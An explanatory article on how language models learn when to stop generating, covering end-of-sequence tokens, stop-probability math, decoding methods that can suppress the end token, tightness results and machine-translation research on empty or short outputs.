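# How language models learn when to stop: end-of-sequence and end-of-turn conventions

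## How a language model's output comes to an end

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece, or token, at a time. Its answer to a question ends when it produces a special token that marks an end, which causes the serving software (the program that runs the model for its users) to halt. The token that marks the end of a whole text, such as a sentence or a document, is called the end-of-sequence token, or EOS. The token that marks the end of one speaker's message in a conversation is called the end-of-turn token. A "stop token" is any token of either kind that the serving software treats as the signal to halt.

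How a model learns where to put the token that ends its output is less obvious. Training may only teach it that texts with a certain form tend to end around a certain point, or may also give it some internal estimate of whether the task is finished. Both would usually produce the same behavior, and a good deal of research is relevant to distinguishing them.

### The generation loop

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, a word or a piece of a word. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens. The procedure starts with single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and most common words are a single token. The end-of-sequence token (EOS) is also an entry in this vocabulary and has a number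 like the others.

Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token. The software then picks one, either by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, or by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable token. Lowering a setting called temperature makes sampling favor the most probable tokens more strongly, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The software appends the new token to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats the process.

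After each token, the software running a language model checks whether to stop. Hugging Face's programming guide *Generation with LLMs* describes the ideal case as a model that has learned when to output EOS; otherwise, generation continues until it reaches a preset maximum length. The software checks for an end token by comparing the new token's number with those that end generation. vLLM, an open-source serving program, accepts a list of these numbers and also has a switch for ignoring EOS, which makes the model continue predicting tokens after the marker. Stopping before the maximum length therefore requires the model to produce an end token and the software to have that token on its list. If the end marker is missing from the list, even a well-trained model will keep generating text after its answer is complete.

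Two other stops come from outside the model. The length limit cuts off the output after a fixed number of tokens, even mid-sentence. (vLLM's default is 16 tokens, so a caller who forgets to set it gets a fragment.) A stop string is ordinary text, such as "END", that the caller chooses in advance, and the software stops the output when the model writes it. The model need not have learned to associate the string with an ending. Commercial services report which kind of stop occurred. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the documentation for programmers who use Claude models, lists separate codes for a response that Claude ended itself, one that reached the length limit and one that hit a stop string, with further codes for cases such as a call to an outside tool.

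*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a statistical treatment of reasoning under token limits, defines the recorded length of an output as the smaller of its natural length and the token cap. An output that hits the cap therefore gives only a lower bound on where the model would have stopped, so counting it as a stop is a mistake when measuring stopping.

*Utilities for Generation*, a Hugging Face manual, shows the difference with a small example. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues a message about an ebook under a limit of 30 tokens, and the text breaks off after "published in 2010. Although". On a second run with the same random seed, the software raises the score of EOS slightly with each token past a set point, and the output ends at the full stop after "2010". When the software raises the score steeply instead, the text ends in the middle of a clause. This is only one example, but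 it suggests that the model already gave EOS a higher probability at the end of the sentence than in the middle of one, so a small increase was enough to end the text there.

### The stop probability and the length of an output

Write h_t for the stop probability at position t: the probability that the model gives to a stop token there, given that it has not stopped before. For an output to have length n, counting the stop token itself, the model has to pass up n − 1 chances to stop and then take the next one. The chance of getting past the first position is 1 − h_1, the chance of then getting past the second is 1 − h_2, and so on. Multiplying gives

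P(length = n) = h_n × (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_(n−1)),

that is, h_n times the product of (1 − h_t) over all t < n. Statisticians use the same formula for the lifetimes of patients and machines, and they call h_t the hazard. The product of (1 − h_t) up to and including position n is the share of outputs that run past n, and the mean length is the sum of these shares, starting with a share of 1 at n = 0.

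Suppose that h_t is 0.01 everywhere. The mean length is 1/0.01, or 100 tokens. The share of outputs longer than 300 tokens is 0.99 to the power 300, about 5%. Half of all outputs end by token 69, and nearly 10% end within the first ten tokens. The most likely length is one token, which means an empty answer. With a cap of 300 tokens, the mean recorded length drops to about 95 because the cap shortens only the long outputs.

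The way of picking tokens changes all this. Under sampling, a stop probability of 0.01 at every position ends the output sooner or later. Under greedy decoding the same model never stops, as long as some other token always has a probability above 0.01. A model can put a sensible probability on stopping and still run to the length limit because of a setting in the software. (Even under sampling an end is not certain if h_t shrinks fast enough as the text grows, and *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) has a formal definition of such non-terminating sequences.)

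In any useful model h_t varies, because it should be close to zero in the middle of a word and much higher after a complete answer. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026), from a group based mainly at Wuhan University, tested which standard distributions fit the lengths of real outputs. The researchers generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chats. The exponential distribution, which is the continuous version of what a constant h_t would produce, passed the test of fit for only 10.7% of the prompts. The log-t distribution, which has a much heavier tail, passed for 93.1%. For the average prompt, the 99th percentile of length was almost 11 times the median, whereas a constant h_t would make it between six and seven times.

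The researchers attribute this to differences in stop probability between responses to the same prompt. A response that has opened a JSON object (a data format in which everything sits between curly braces) has almost no chance of stopping until it closes the brace. Mixing such responses with ones that are more likely to stop makes very long outputs more common. If half the responses have h = 0.05 and half have h = 1/180, the mean length is still 100 tokens, but about 9% run past 300 instead of 5%, and about 0.2% run past 1,000 instead of 0.004%. The researchers prove the general version under an assumption about how common very low stop rates are. If the density of responses with rate p behaves like c·p^(α−1) near zero, for some positive constants c and α, the share running past n falls in proportion to 1/n^α, far more slowly than the exponential decline of the constant case. The proof does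 not show why the rates differ, and it would apply equally to an unclosed brace or an unfinished argument.

The formula can also be used to predict the length of an output before the model writes anything. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui (2026), in *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models*, did this with models that fill in a stretch of blank positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They ran each model once on the blank stretch, read off the probability of EOS at every position, and computed the expected length, treating the positions as independent. Setting the output length to that estimate made generation three to seven times faster with no measurable loss of accuracy. When they instead gave every problem in a benchmark the same average length, accuracy fell by about three points on one benchmark of varied reasoning problems, and the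 change on the other four was too small to separate from noise. The EOS probabilities therefore seem to carry some information about the individual prompt, though much of the gain comes from knowing the typical length for the type of problem.

### What the training loss teaches about ends

A model learns its stop probabilities the same way it learns every other probability, by training on existing text with the next-token loss. At each position, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Where that token is an end marker, the loss is −log h_t, and training pushes h_t up. At every other position, the stop token is incorrect, so training pushes h_t down. In a text of 500 tokens whose only end marker is the last token, training therefore pushes h_t up at one position and down at the other 499.

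It follows that the loss is lowest when the stop probability matches the frequency of ends. Imagine many places in the training data that look alike to the model, of which a fraction q are followed by the end marker. The part of the average charge that depends on h is

−q log h − (1 − q) log(1 − h),

which is smallest at h = q. If three in ten such places are ends, the best value is 0.3. Baptista and colleagues give the general result: a model flexible enough to represent the true next-token probabilities has its lowest expected loss when it reproduces them. Calibration of stopping is the agreement between the stop probability and how often an end really belongs at such positions. The loss favours calibration to the training data, and that is worth having only so far as the ends in the data are in the right places. Nor does it promise anything about text unlike the training data.

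Trainers can also exclude some tokens from the loss. A loss mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per token, that multiplies each token's loss before the losses are summed. The model isn't trained to predict tokens masked with a zero, but it still reads them as context. In training on conversations, a common choice is to mask the user's messages and count only the assistant's. If the mask also covers the end marker, the model sees where messages end but isn't trained to produce the marker itself, while it is still trained to continue at every other point in the assistant's messages.

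Each training stage gives the model different kinds of endings to learn from. Pretraining comes first and applies the next-token loss to a large body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, to produce a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same loss to a much smaller set of example conversations in a fixed format, with markers at the ends of turns. Reward training usually follows, in which the model writes whole outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, including the places where they stopped.

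### Two explanations of a stop

A model stops by convention when it ends its output because training texts of the same format, length or wording end there, whether or not the task is complete. It stops by task judgment when an internal estimate that the request has been met raises the stop probability. In both cases the stop probability depends on h_t, and the disagreement is over which features of the text change h_t.

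The argument that models stop by convention is that the next-token loss measures how well they predict where the training texts end, not whether they have finished a task. Surface signs such as a closing offer of further help, a summary paragraph, or a normal length for that kind of reply predict those endings rather well. A model that relied only on such signs would stop in the right place on most ordinary requests, so nobody would notice that it was relying on them.

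The same loss gives a reason to expect that models learn to judge whether a task is complete. If a prompt asks for seven rivers, one per line, the text looks the same after the fifth river as after the seventh. A model can tell the two places apart only by counting the rivers and comparing the count with the number requested. A model that does this will predict the end of the list better than one that relies on shallow signs, so training favours whatever estimate of completion the network can compute.

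Some cases fall in between. The JSON format requires a closing brace, but an object without one is also unfinished work.

Anthropic's documentation has some evidence that Claude stops by convention and some that it stops because it judges the task complete. Claude sometimes sends an empty reply after an outside tool returns a result. This can happen when a programmer adds text after every tool result. The history then shows the user speaking at each of these points, and Claude ends its turn to fit the pattern. In the worked example, the tool has returned the sum the user wanted but nobody has told the user, so this is a very clear case of convention. Another cause is sending Claude's completed response back with nothing added. Anthropic's explanation that Claude "already determined it's done" suggests task judgment, but convention explains the behaviour equally well, since end markers in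 training conversations come right after complete replies. Both examples come from notes for programmers and aren't backed by controlled comparisons.

The underlying difficulty is that good training data puts the end marker where the task is finished, so a model can predict the marker with nearly the same loss by estimating whether the task is complete or by recognizing what endings look like. Distinguishing the two would require answers that look finished when they aren't, or unfinished when they are, and people who prepare training data carefully remove those examples.

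Researchers can separate the marker from the completion of a task by removing the marker from training, or by moving it to places where nothing has finished, and then checking whether the model's stopping points change to match. If the model stops wherever the trainers put the marker, convention is enough to explain the behavior. If its stop probability still rises at completed tasks when fine-tuning never taught it to, something besides the fine-tuning convention is responsible, possibly conventions learned in pretraining.

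Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that reads some quantity, such as the number of tokens still to come, from the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes while making a prediction). A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the stop probability depends on it. To test that, researchers have to alter the hidden state and check whether h_t changes.

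*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) combines both methods. The researchers trained otherwise identical networks with and without the task of predicting EOS, on three kinds of problem. They made all the networks write to the correct length so that stopping could not affect the score. The networks trained with EOS did worse on outputs longer than those in training, and their hidden states tracked the length of the text so far in a way the others' did not. These networks seem to have learned when to stop largely by learning how long outputs usually are.

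The remaining kind of evidence comes from tasks whose right length differs from the usual one. A model that stops by convention should end too early on an unusually long task and pad an unusually short one. "Answer in one word" is a poor test, because training conversations contain many such instructions followed by short replies, so obeying it may be another convention. A sum with more digits than any in training is a better test, because only the calculation determines where the answer should end.

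## Why sequence models were given an end symbol

The end symbol is older than neural language models. In the 1990s, a language model was usually an n-gram model, a table of word probabilities in which each word depends only on the one or two words before it. Speech recognition programs used these tables to choose between possible transcriptions of a recording. The transcriptions could differ in length, so the model needed a single probability distribution over sentences of all lengths, and multiplying word probabilities alone doesn't produce one.

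### One distribution over all lengths

Without an end symbol, a language model's probabilities for all strings sum to infinity, as Chen and Goodman (1998) point out in a footnote to *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*. If a vocabulary has two words, a and b, each with a probability of 0.5 at every position, the two one-word strings have probabilities of 0.5 each, which sum to 1. The four two-word strings have probabilities of 0.25 each, which also sum to 1, and every further length adds another 1. The model has a separate distribution for each length and does not define how likely one length is relative to another. The probability it gives "a b" is the chance that a text begins with "a b", and every such text also begins with "a", so the same text is counted at more than one length.

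The two-word example comes from the 1999 doctoral thesis of Michael Collins, a computer scientist who worked on parsing. Infante Lopez (2005) goes through it in detail in *Two-Level Probabilistic Grammars for Natural Language Parsing*. Collins fixed the problem by adding a third outcome, STOP. Suppose a and b each have probability 0.25 and STOP has 0.5. The empty string, which had no defined probability before, now has 0.5. Each one-word string has 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and each two-word string has 0.03125. The 2^n strings of length n have a total probability of 0.5^(n+1), so the sum over all lengths is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. *Language Models*, a chapter of university course notes, illustrates the same idea with a die that has a word on each face. Someone who writes sentences by rolling it needs at least one face that means "stop rolling".

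An n-gram model's stop probability comes from counting. Chen and Goodman give an example with three training sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". "Book" occurs twice and ends a sentence once, so the probability of an end after "book" is 1/2. The sentence "John read a book" has probability 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 0.06, where the last factor is the probability of the end symbol. Chen and Goodman also count the end symbol as a word when they score a model on new text, so predicting ends badly worsens the score.

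The end symbol matters more when sequences are short. *Head-Driven Statistical Models for Natural Language Parsing* (Collins, 2003) describes a parser (a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence) that builds each phrase outward from its main word. It adds modifiers on the left until it generates STOP, then does the same on the right. These sequences of modifiers are mostly of length zero, one or two. Collins thought that the symbol might not be too significant in speech recognition, where strings are often long. In "Last week IBM bought Lotus", the main clause has two modifiers to the left of the verb phrase and none to the right, so two of the five factors in its probability are STOP probabilities. These probabilities also reflect grammar, because the model learns which phrases tend to take no further modifier.

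In all of this, the model stops purely by convention. A table that uses only the previous word cannot estimate whether anything is finished, but it can still learn that sentences often end after "book" and almost never after "the".

### When the probabilities fail to add up to one

A model with an end symbol in its vocabulary may still never stop. Suppose a model at each step generates *a* with probability 0.7, generates *b* with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1, but after a *b* can only generate more *b*'s. It stops before the first *b* a third of the time. Otherwise it never stops, so the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1/3. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) use this example in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* to introduce tightness. A model is tight if it assigns zero probability to infinite strings.

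Infante Lopez raised the same objection to Collins's argument, with a model that has a STOP symbol and still enters an endless loop half the time. Collins's parser was safe because its probabilities came from counts, not for the reason he gave. If every training text ends in STOP, every word in those texts has some path to an end, so a model built from the counts has no trap like the one after b. As early as 1973, Booth and Thompson stated a condition under which a grammar that assigns probabilities to sentences finishes generating with probability one.

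Neural networks don't store counts, so they need another test. Du and colleagues give a sufficient condition: a model is tight if, at every position t and whatever the text so far, the stop probability is at least f(t), where the sum f(1) + f(2) + f(3) + … grows without limit. The stop probability can therefore shrink toward zero as the text gets longer, provided it doesn't shrink too fast.

Two cases show where the line falls. Let h_t = 1/(t+1), so that the model stops with probability 1/2 at the first position, 1/3 at the second, and so on. The chance of surviving n steps is

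1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This goes to zero, so the model always ends. It is in no hurry, though: one output in a thousand runs past 999 tokens, and the mean length is infinite, since the survival shares 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … have no finite sum.

Now let h_t = 1/(t+1)². Each factor 1 − 1/(t+1)² equals t(t+2)/(t+1)², and the same kind of cancelling shows that the chance of surviving n steps is (n+2)/(2(n+1)). This chance is 3/4 after one step and 0.505 after a hundred, and it approaches 1/2 as n grows. So half of the probability belongs to texts that never end, even though the model could have stopped at every position.

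So a positive stop probability at every position doesn't guarantee that a model is tight. It isn't necessary either, since a model that stops with probability 0.1 at even positions and never at odd ones is tight.

Du and colleagues then prove that every transformer of fixed depth, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is tight. A transformer's inputs come from a finite vocabulary and pass through a fixed number of continuous layers, so its hidden states stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes. This keeps the probability of EOS above some fixed positive number at every position, so the sum of these probabilities over endless positions is infinite. The same proof covers recurrent networks, an older design that reads tokens one at a time and carries a running state, provided that the state is bounded. If the state is unbounded, the guarantee can fail.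 One small recurrent network in the paper stops with probability 1/(e^t + 1) at step t, and it assigns about 30% of its probability to endless strings.

The theorem for transformers is weaker in practice than it sounds, because an end-symbol probability of at least one in a billion at every step is enough for tightness but would allow a mean length of up to a billion tokens.

### How decoding can remove the end symbol

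Tightness is also a property of the model's own probabilities, which most software changes before picking a token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token. These methods are meant to avoid strange, improbable words, but they can also remove EOS.

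If a model's stop probability is again 0.01 at every step and ten words share the rest equally, each word has a probability of 0.099. Top-k sampling with k = 10 keeps only those ten words, so it never picks EOS and the output never ends. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 has the same result, because nine words reach only 0.891 and adding the tenth brings the total to 0.99, which passes the threshold before EOS is included.

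Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that this can happen even with a model that is itself certain to end. They constructed a network that always ranks EOS last in the vocabulary but keeps its probability above a fixed floor. Full sampling from this network ends with probability 1, but any decoding method that drops even the single least probable token runs forever. Training on finite texts doesn't rule out such a network, and Welleck and colleagues suspect this is partly because ordinary training never runs the decoder. The loss rewards a good probability for EOS but doesn't measure whether EOS ever ranks first.

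A proof that some network behaves this way doesn't show that trained networks do. Welleck and colleagues trained recurrent networks on sentences from Wikipedia, gave them the first ten tokens of a test sentence, and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. With full sampling, every continuation ended before that limit. With greedy decoding, 12.35% failed to end for a simple recurrent network and 1.53% for an LSTM, a recurrent network with a better memory. Keeping more candidate tokens reduced these rates. Top-k sampling with k = 2 left about 0.01% unfinished for both networks, and nucleus sampling with a low threshold of 0.2 left 0.06% and 0.13%, respectively.

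The rate was much higher for the smallest GPT-2, a transformer with 117 million parameters, fine-tuned to continue and end single lines of Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, 37.91% of its continuations reached the limit, which here was only 500 tokens. Some of these might have ended later, so the figure may overstate how many would never end, but the real continuations were seldom close to 500 tokens long.

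The sample texts suggest how it happens. One continuation repeats "The One" in a list of titles until it reaches the limit. Each pass through a loop gives the network a context similar to the last, so if it didn't produce EOS on the first pass, it probably won't on later ones.

### Models that must eventually stop

The simplest repair is to keep EOS among the candidates whatever its rank, as Welleck and colleagues did for top-k and nucleus sampling. EOS is then at least as probable as under full sampling, so a model with a bounded state is certain to stop eventually. This doesn't help greedy decoding, which keeps only one candidate at each step.

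For greedy decoding they changed the model instead. Their self-terminating model computes the stop probability separately from the probabilities of the other tokens, as

h_t = 1 − s_1 × s_2 × … × s_t,

where each s is a number between 0 and 1 − ε that the network works out from its hidden state, and ε is a small constant that the researchers choose. Each step multiplies in another number below one, so the product can only shrink and h_t can only rise. It is always at least 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Once this floor passes one half, EOS must be the most probable token, and greedy decoding stops.

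How soon that happens depends on ε. The floor passes one half after about 69 tokens if ε is 0.01, 690 if it is 0.001, and 6,900 if it is 0.0001. Consistent with this, every continuation from the recurrent networks ended within 1,500 tokens at the two larger values, but a few ran longer at the smallest.

Guaranteeing that the models' output would end raised their perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, and lower is better. For the simple recurrent network, it rose from 186 to 192 with ε at 0.001 and to 229 with ε at 0.01. For GPT-2, self-termination cut the share of unfinished continuations from 37.91% to zero but raised perplexity from 20.92 to 27.25, a large loss of quality.

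*A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* traces the loss to the rule that h_t can only rise. Imagine a training set with two texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl". After "boy" the right stop probability is one half. After the comma it should drop to almost nothing, and a self-terminating model can't lower it. The 2022 version keeps the floor and gives up the rule. Its stop probability is

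h_t = λ_t + (1 − λ_t) × (1 − (1 − ε)^t),

where λ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each position. The stop probability can move up and down anywhere between the floor and 1, and since the floor still climbs to 1, an end remains certain under greedy, top-k and nucleus decoding.

The researchers again fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, ten times for each setting, and counted the greedy continuations that ran past 1,000 tokens. An ordinary GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.72, and 27% of its continuations were unfinished at that length. The table lists the two designs and the length at which their shared floor exceeds one half.

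| ε | Floor passes one half at | Perplexity, rising only | Perplexity, non-monotonic | Unfinished, non-monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | about 69,000 tokens | 21.16 | 20.69 | 23% |
| 0.00005 | about 13,900 tokens | 21.19 | 20.76 | 24% |
| 0.0001 | about 6,900 tokens | 21.21 | 20.86 | 22% |
| 0.0005 | about 1,390 tokens | 21.80 | 21.63 | 7% |

The non-monotonic design predicts text better than the older one at every setting. But the setting that doesn't raise perplexity reduces unfinished continuations only from 27% to 23%, well within the spread between runs. Its guarantee of ending takes effect only after tens of thousands of tokens, while GPT-2 can handle 1,024. Only the largest ε shortened many outputs, and it raised perplexity by about 0.9 points. The older design did even worse within the 1,024-token limit. With ε at 0.00001 and nucleus sampling at 0.2, it left 73% of continuations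 unfinished, against 25% for the ordinary model. Top-k sampling with k = 2 left none unfinished with any of the three models, so changing the decoder did more than either new design.

The researchers also plotted the stop probability along real Wikipedia passages. In the ordinary and non-monotonic GPT-2 models, it jumped where the text could have ended, such as after a full stop, and fell again when the text continued. The models had learned from fine-tuning where texts are likely to end. A floor under h_t doesn't help a model choose where to stop, because it rises with the token count alone, regardless of whether the paragraph is finished. The end symbol makes it possible for a model to stop, and a floor can guarantee that it does, but the model has to learn the right place to stop from the training texts.

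The proof that decoding can remove EOS applies to a model of any size, provided the model ranks EOS with the other tokens and the decoder discards the low-ranked ones. But these rates are a poor guide to how often a large model fails to stop. They come from networks of at most 124 million parameters, trained to end sentences or single lines of Wikipedia, and the high rates mostly come from greedy decoding. A model with different training data could rank EOS first nearly every time an answer is complete, and then it would hardly matter which tokens the decoder discarded.

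## What translation models learned about when to stop

Between 2016 and 2020, machine translation researchers learned a good deal about how neural networks stop, mostly while trying to explain why translations came out too short. A source sentence determines the length of its translation fairly closely, whereas the first ten tokens of a Wikipedia line do little to determine the length of the rest. It is also easy to see that half a translation is unfinished.

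A translation model of that period had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which used these numbers to write the translation.

### A word counter in the hidden state

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) describes how earlier, statistical translation systems controlled output length explicitly. One early IBM model had a table with the probability of each output length for each source length. After training on clean data, the probability of translating 21 words into none would be zero. A later IBM model assigned each source word a number of output words. In phrase-based systems, the decoder could stop only once every source phrase had produced some text. Even so, designers had to add a bonus for each output word to prevent short translations.

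Neural models had only EOS and the next-token loss, yet with ordinary decoding their translations were usually about the right length. Xing Shi, Kevin Knight and Deniz Yuret investigated why in *Why Neural Translations Are the Right Length* (2016). As Shi and colleagues later summarized the result, an individual hidden unit had learned to count. Its value fell with each source word the encoder read and rose with each word the decoder generated. Under greedy decoding, the probability of EOS rose sharply around when the value returned to zero.

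This is more than a habit of stopping at a typical length, because the count depends on the particular source sentence. But the unit measures quantity and ignores content. A decoder that translated one clause twice and skipped another of the same length would still bring the count back to zero on schedule. So the counter falls somewhere between convention and task judgment. It estimates how much text this sentence needs, which is usually a good guide to whether the translation is complete. (The timing alone also doesn't prove that the unit causes the rise in the stop probability.)

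### Wider searches and shorter translations

A translation program normally searches for the output its model gives the highest probability. It can't check every output, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more outputs of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most programs used beam search, which keeps only the k most probable partial translations at each step. With k = 1, this is greedy decoding. A wider beam finds more probable outputs, but they are often worse translations. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles listed this problem in 2017 as one of six open challenges for neural translation.

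Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, traced the problem to stopping. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences an output shares with a human translation. With a beam of 10, their Russian–English model scored 24.9, and its translations were 90% as long as the human ones. With a beam of 1,000, it scored 3.7, its translations were 31% as long, and 37.3% of them contained only the EOS token.

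Murray and Chiang's explanation is that the program scores an output by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each of these is negative, so every extra word lowers the score. An empty translation's score has only one term, for EOS. In their example, "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", the empty translation scores −10.1, a probability of about one in 24,000, and ranks 622nd among the candidates at the first step. A narrow beam drops it immediately. But by the third step the correct translation has fallen below −10.1, and it can only fall further, so a beam wide enough to have kept the empty translation will return it.

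If a model gives slightly too much probability to a wrong word, the words that follow may fit badly and lower the score. Nothing follows EOS, so no later token can offset the extra probability given to an early EOS. To correct for this, Murray and Chiang added a fixed reward for each word, much like the bonus in the older systems, and this brought BLEU back up to 25.7 with a beam of 1,000. The best reward ranged from about 0.35 to 1.2 depending on the language pair and beam, so they recommended setting it separately for every model.

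Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find a translation model's most probable output. A translation's score can only fall as the text grows, so their program could abandon a partial translation as soon as its score dropped below that of the best complete one found so far. They tested an English-to-German transformer on 2,169 sentences, and for 51.8% of them the most probable output was the empty translation. Greedy decoding and beam search with a beam of 10 never returned an empty translation. The beam search scored 30.3 BLEU, against 2.1 for exact search, because it usually missed the most probable output.

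The empty translation was the most probable output for 47.7% of sentences in a system built from LSTMs and 25.8% in a larger transformer. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, it was nearly always the most probable. Ruling out very short outputs didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required at least a quarter of the source length, many of the most probable outputs were only slightly longer than that. But the model's most probable output was a good translation when it had the right length. When they forced exact search to produce exactly as many tokens as the human translation, it scored 37.9 BLEU on the sentences that they could finish computing, slightly better than the 37.0 of beam search.

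An empty translation can be the most probable single output even when a model is very unlikely to stop at once, because a long sentence has many good translations and the remaining probability is split among them. In the German–English model that Shi and colleagues studied, the probability of stopping at the first token was about one in 12,000, so sampling would hardly ever have produced an empty output. Even that was surprisingly high, given that the training data had no empty translations.

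### How often a confident end was right

Stopping too early also matters when a model is nearly sure it should stop. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) checked the probabilities of six publicly available translation models against human translations. At every position, the model was given the preceding words from the human translation, so its own earlier mistakes could not affect the result.

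EOS was much worse calibrated than the other frequent tokens. In a four-layer English–German LSTM model, only 60% of the EOS predictions with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 were correct. In the other 40%, the human translator had written more. The LSTM models generally gave EOS too much probability, while the one transformer gave it too little.

This result surprised Kumar and Sarawagi, because the next-token loss rewards calibration. A trained network can still fall short of the best possible one, though, especially on a test set from a different source. They suggested that the models might not be using enough of the available signals, and in particular the share of the source sentence that they had already translated, which is called coverage. A translation model of this kind has attention weights, which determine how much each source token contributes to the next output word. Kumar and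 Sarawagi counted a source token as covered once its weights added up to more than 0.35. They then added

log σ(w₁ × (c − w₂))

to the score of EOS, where c is the covered share of the source, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and w₁ and w₂ are numbers fitted on separate data. When c is low, σ is close to zero, its logarithm is strongly negative, and EOS becomes much less likely.

With this term and a second correction for all tokens, the average calibration error of the four-layer model fell from 4.8 to 2.4 percentage points. On other models, BLEU rose by up to 0.4 and fell less as the beam grew wider. Kumar and Sarawagi applied both corrections together, so the size of the coverage effect is unclear. Still, coverage is much closer to "the task is done" than a word count is, and its usefulness for correcting EOS suggests that the networks were not already making full use of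 it.

Kumar and Sarawagi found that their transformer underestimated EOS. They also found that it gave too little probability to its likeliest tokens and too much to its unlikely ones. EOS is among the likely tokens at the end of a sentence and among the unlikely ones at the first position. The same model can therefore give EOS too little probability where a translation should end and too much at the start, where it would produce an empty translation.

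### Two causes of the empty translation

Shi and colleagues asked why training doesn't reduce the probability of an empty translation to zero. They trained four models, one for each direction between German and English and between Chinese and Japanese, and ran each on 200 sentences with a beam size of 512. About half of the translations between German and English were empty, compared with 1% to 3% of those between Chinese and Japanese.

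The smaller cause was label smoothing, a common training method that discourages overconfidence. It sets the target probability for the correct token at about 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the other 0.1 over the whole vocabulary. This slightly lowers the probability the model gives to every token of a real translation. In the German–English model, the average log-probability per token of the human translation fell from −0.40 without smoothing to −0.51 with it.

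Without smoothing, a 20-word translation scores about 20 × (−0.40) = −8.0, which is higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing, the 20-word translation scores 20 × (−0.51) = −10.2, which is lower than the empty translation's −9.41. Smoothing made the empty output slightly less probable in this model, but it lowered the real translation's score by much more. Dividing the empty output's score by the score per word gives the length at which an average translation starts to score lower than the empty one, which is about 22 words without smoothing and 18 with it. This is also why long sentences were affected most.

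Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, later derived the size of this penalty. Multiplying every correct token's probability by 0.9 adds log 0.9, or about −0.105, to the score for each token, which is close to the drops of 0.10 to 0.11 that Shi and colleagues had measured in their four models. The penalty also limits how long the highest-scoring translation can be. In a model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly, with a vocabulary of 32,000, EOS always has a probability of at least 0.1/32,000, and no token has a probability much more than 0.9. Since 0.9 to the power of 121 is less than 0.1/32,000, any translation of 121 tokens or more must score below the empty one, whatever the source sentence.

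But smoothing can't be the whole cause, because 43% of the German–English outputs were still empty without it, compared with 52.5% with it. Liang and colleagues reached the same conclusion by subtracting the effect of smoothing during decoding. For English–Chinese with a beam of 200, subtracting the amount that smoothing adds raised BLEU from 23.7 to 24.0, while subtracting a thousand times as much raised it to 26.5. The larger correction must have been offsetting some other bias as well.

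Shi and colleagues traced most of the rest to the use of the same token to end every sentence. To score a token, the network multiplies its current hidden state by a fixed list of numbers for that token. EOS's single list has to produce a high score at the end of both five-word and fifty-word sentences. This also raises its score at positions where EOS never occurs in training, including the first. In the German–English model without smoothing, the log-probability of EOS at the first position was −8.94, while that of the least likely word was −27.50. EOS was therefore about a hundred million times more probable than that word, although no training translation began with EOS.

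If this is right, the effect should be stronger when the length of the translation is harder to predict from the source, because EOS then has to be plausible over a wider range of positions. This fits the difference between the language pairs. For a given source length, the uncertainty about the target length was equivalent to about 27 equally likely lengths in the English–German data and 12 in the Japanese–Chinese data. Shi and colleagues then removed English–German sentence pairs with unusual lengths from the training set. Keeping the most common 75% of target lengths for each source length cut empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping the most common 50% cut them to 1%. (Such a filter probably also removes many badly matched pairs, so the range of lengths may not be the only thing that changed.)

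In a more direct test, Shi and colleagues replaced the shared end token with 512 new ones, one for each output length, and ended each training sentence with the token for its length. The decoder halted only when it produced the end token that matched its current position. The share of empty German–English outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and the log-probability of ending at the first position fell from −9.41 to −30.7.

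Shi and colleagues trained the new end tokens without label smoothing, so the comparison changes two things at once. The lack of smoothing can't account for most of the drop, since removing it everywhere had still left 43% of outputs empty. The translations also remained short, at 74% of the human length, up from 26%. The researchers didn't compare the quality of the two kinds of model in detail, so the result explains the empty outputs but doesn't show that anyone should build a translator this way.

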